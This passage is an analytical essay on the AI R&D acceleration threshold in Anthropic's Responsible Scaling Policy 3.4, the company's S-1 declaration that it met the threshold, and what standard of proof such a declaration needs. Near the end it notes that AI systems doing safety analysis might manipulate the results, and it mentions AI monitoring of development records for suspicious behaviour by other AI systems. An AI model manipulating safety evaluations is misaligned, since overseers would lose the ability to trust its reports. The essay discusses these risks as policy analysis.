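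Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or its progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best extended period it has seen without such help.
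- It must be "plausible" that automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the combined gain would be 81-fold a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which normally takes three years.

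The standard of proof is deliberately low in places. Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI caused the doubling, only that this is plausible, and it doesn't have to wait for the doubling to happen. The threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, and it would be of little use if it required conclusive proof. Thorstad would rightly reject such a low standard for believing in an intelligence explosion. Anthropic never says how probable a doubling must be before it counts as expected, which is a weakness.

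On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its share sale. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared in the filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

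Others had given different answers to much the same question. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by mid-July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements are compatible because they concern different dates, and one is about a single model while the declaration is about the company's future progress.

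Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectation. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model, and the company admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. The declaration is therefore useful evidence of what the company believes, but weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating. It also isn't a claim that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since the threshold doesn't require staff and computing power to stay fixed.

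The amount of evidence needed to declare the threshold met should depend on what the company must then do. Anthropic's original policy would have stopped it from training more capable models unless it could be certain of their safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The 2026 policy instead commits the company to plans such as ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and AI systems that search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. These measures burden the company much less than a halt would, so a lower standard of proof makes sense for them. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met without thinking the evidence strong enough to justify a halt.

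The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which reverse the burden of proof. Once a developer reaches the threshold, it should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither outsiders nor its own employees could use them to cause one. Anthropic asks for very high standards of evidence because AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis and might be able to manipulate the results.

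Anthropic commits to following these recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
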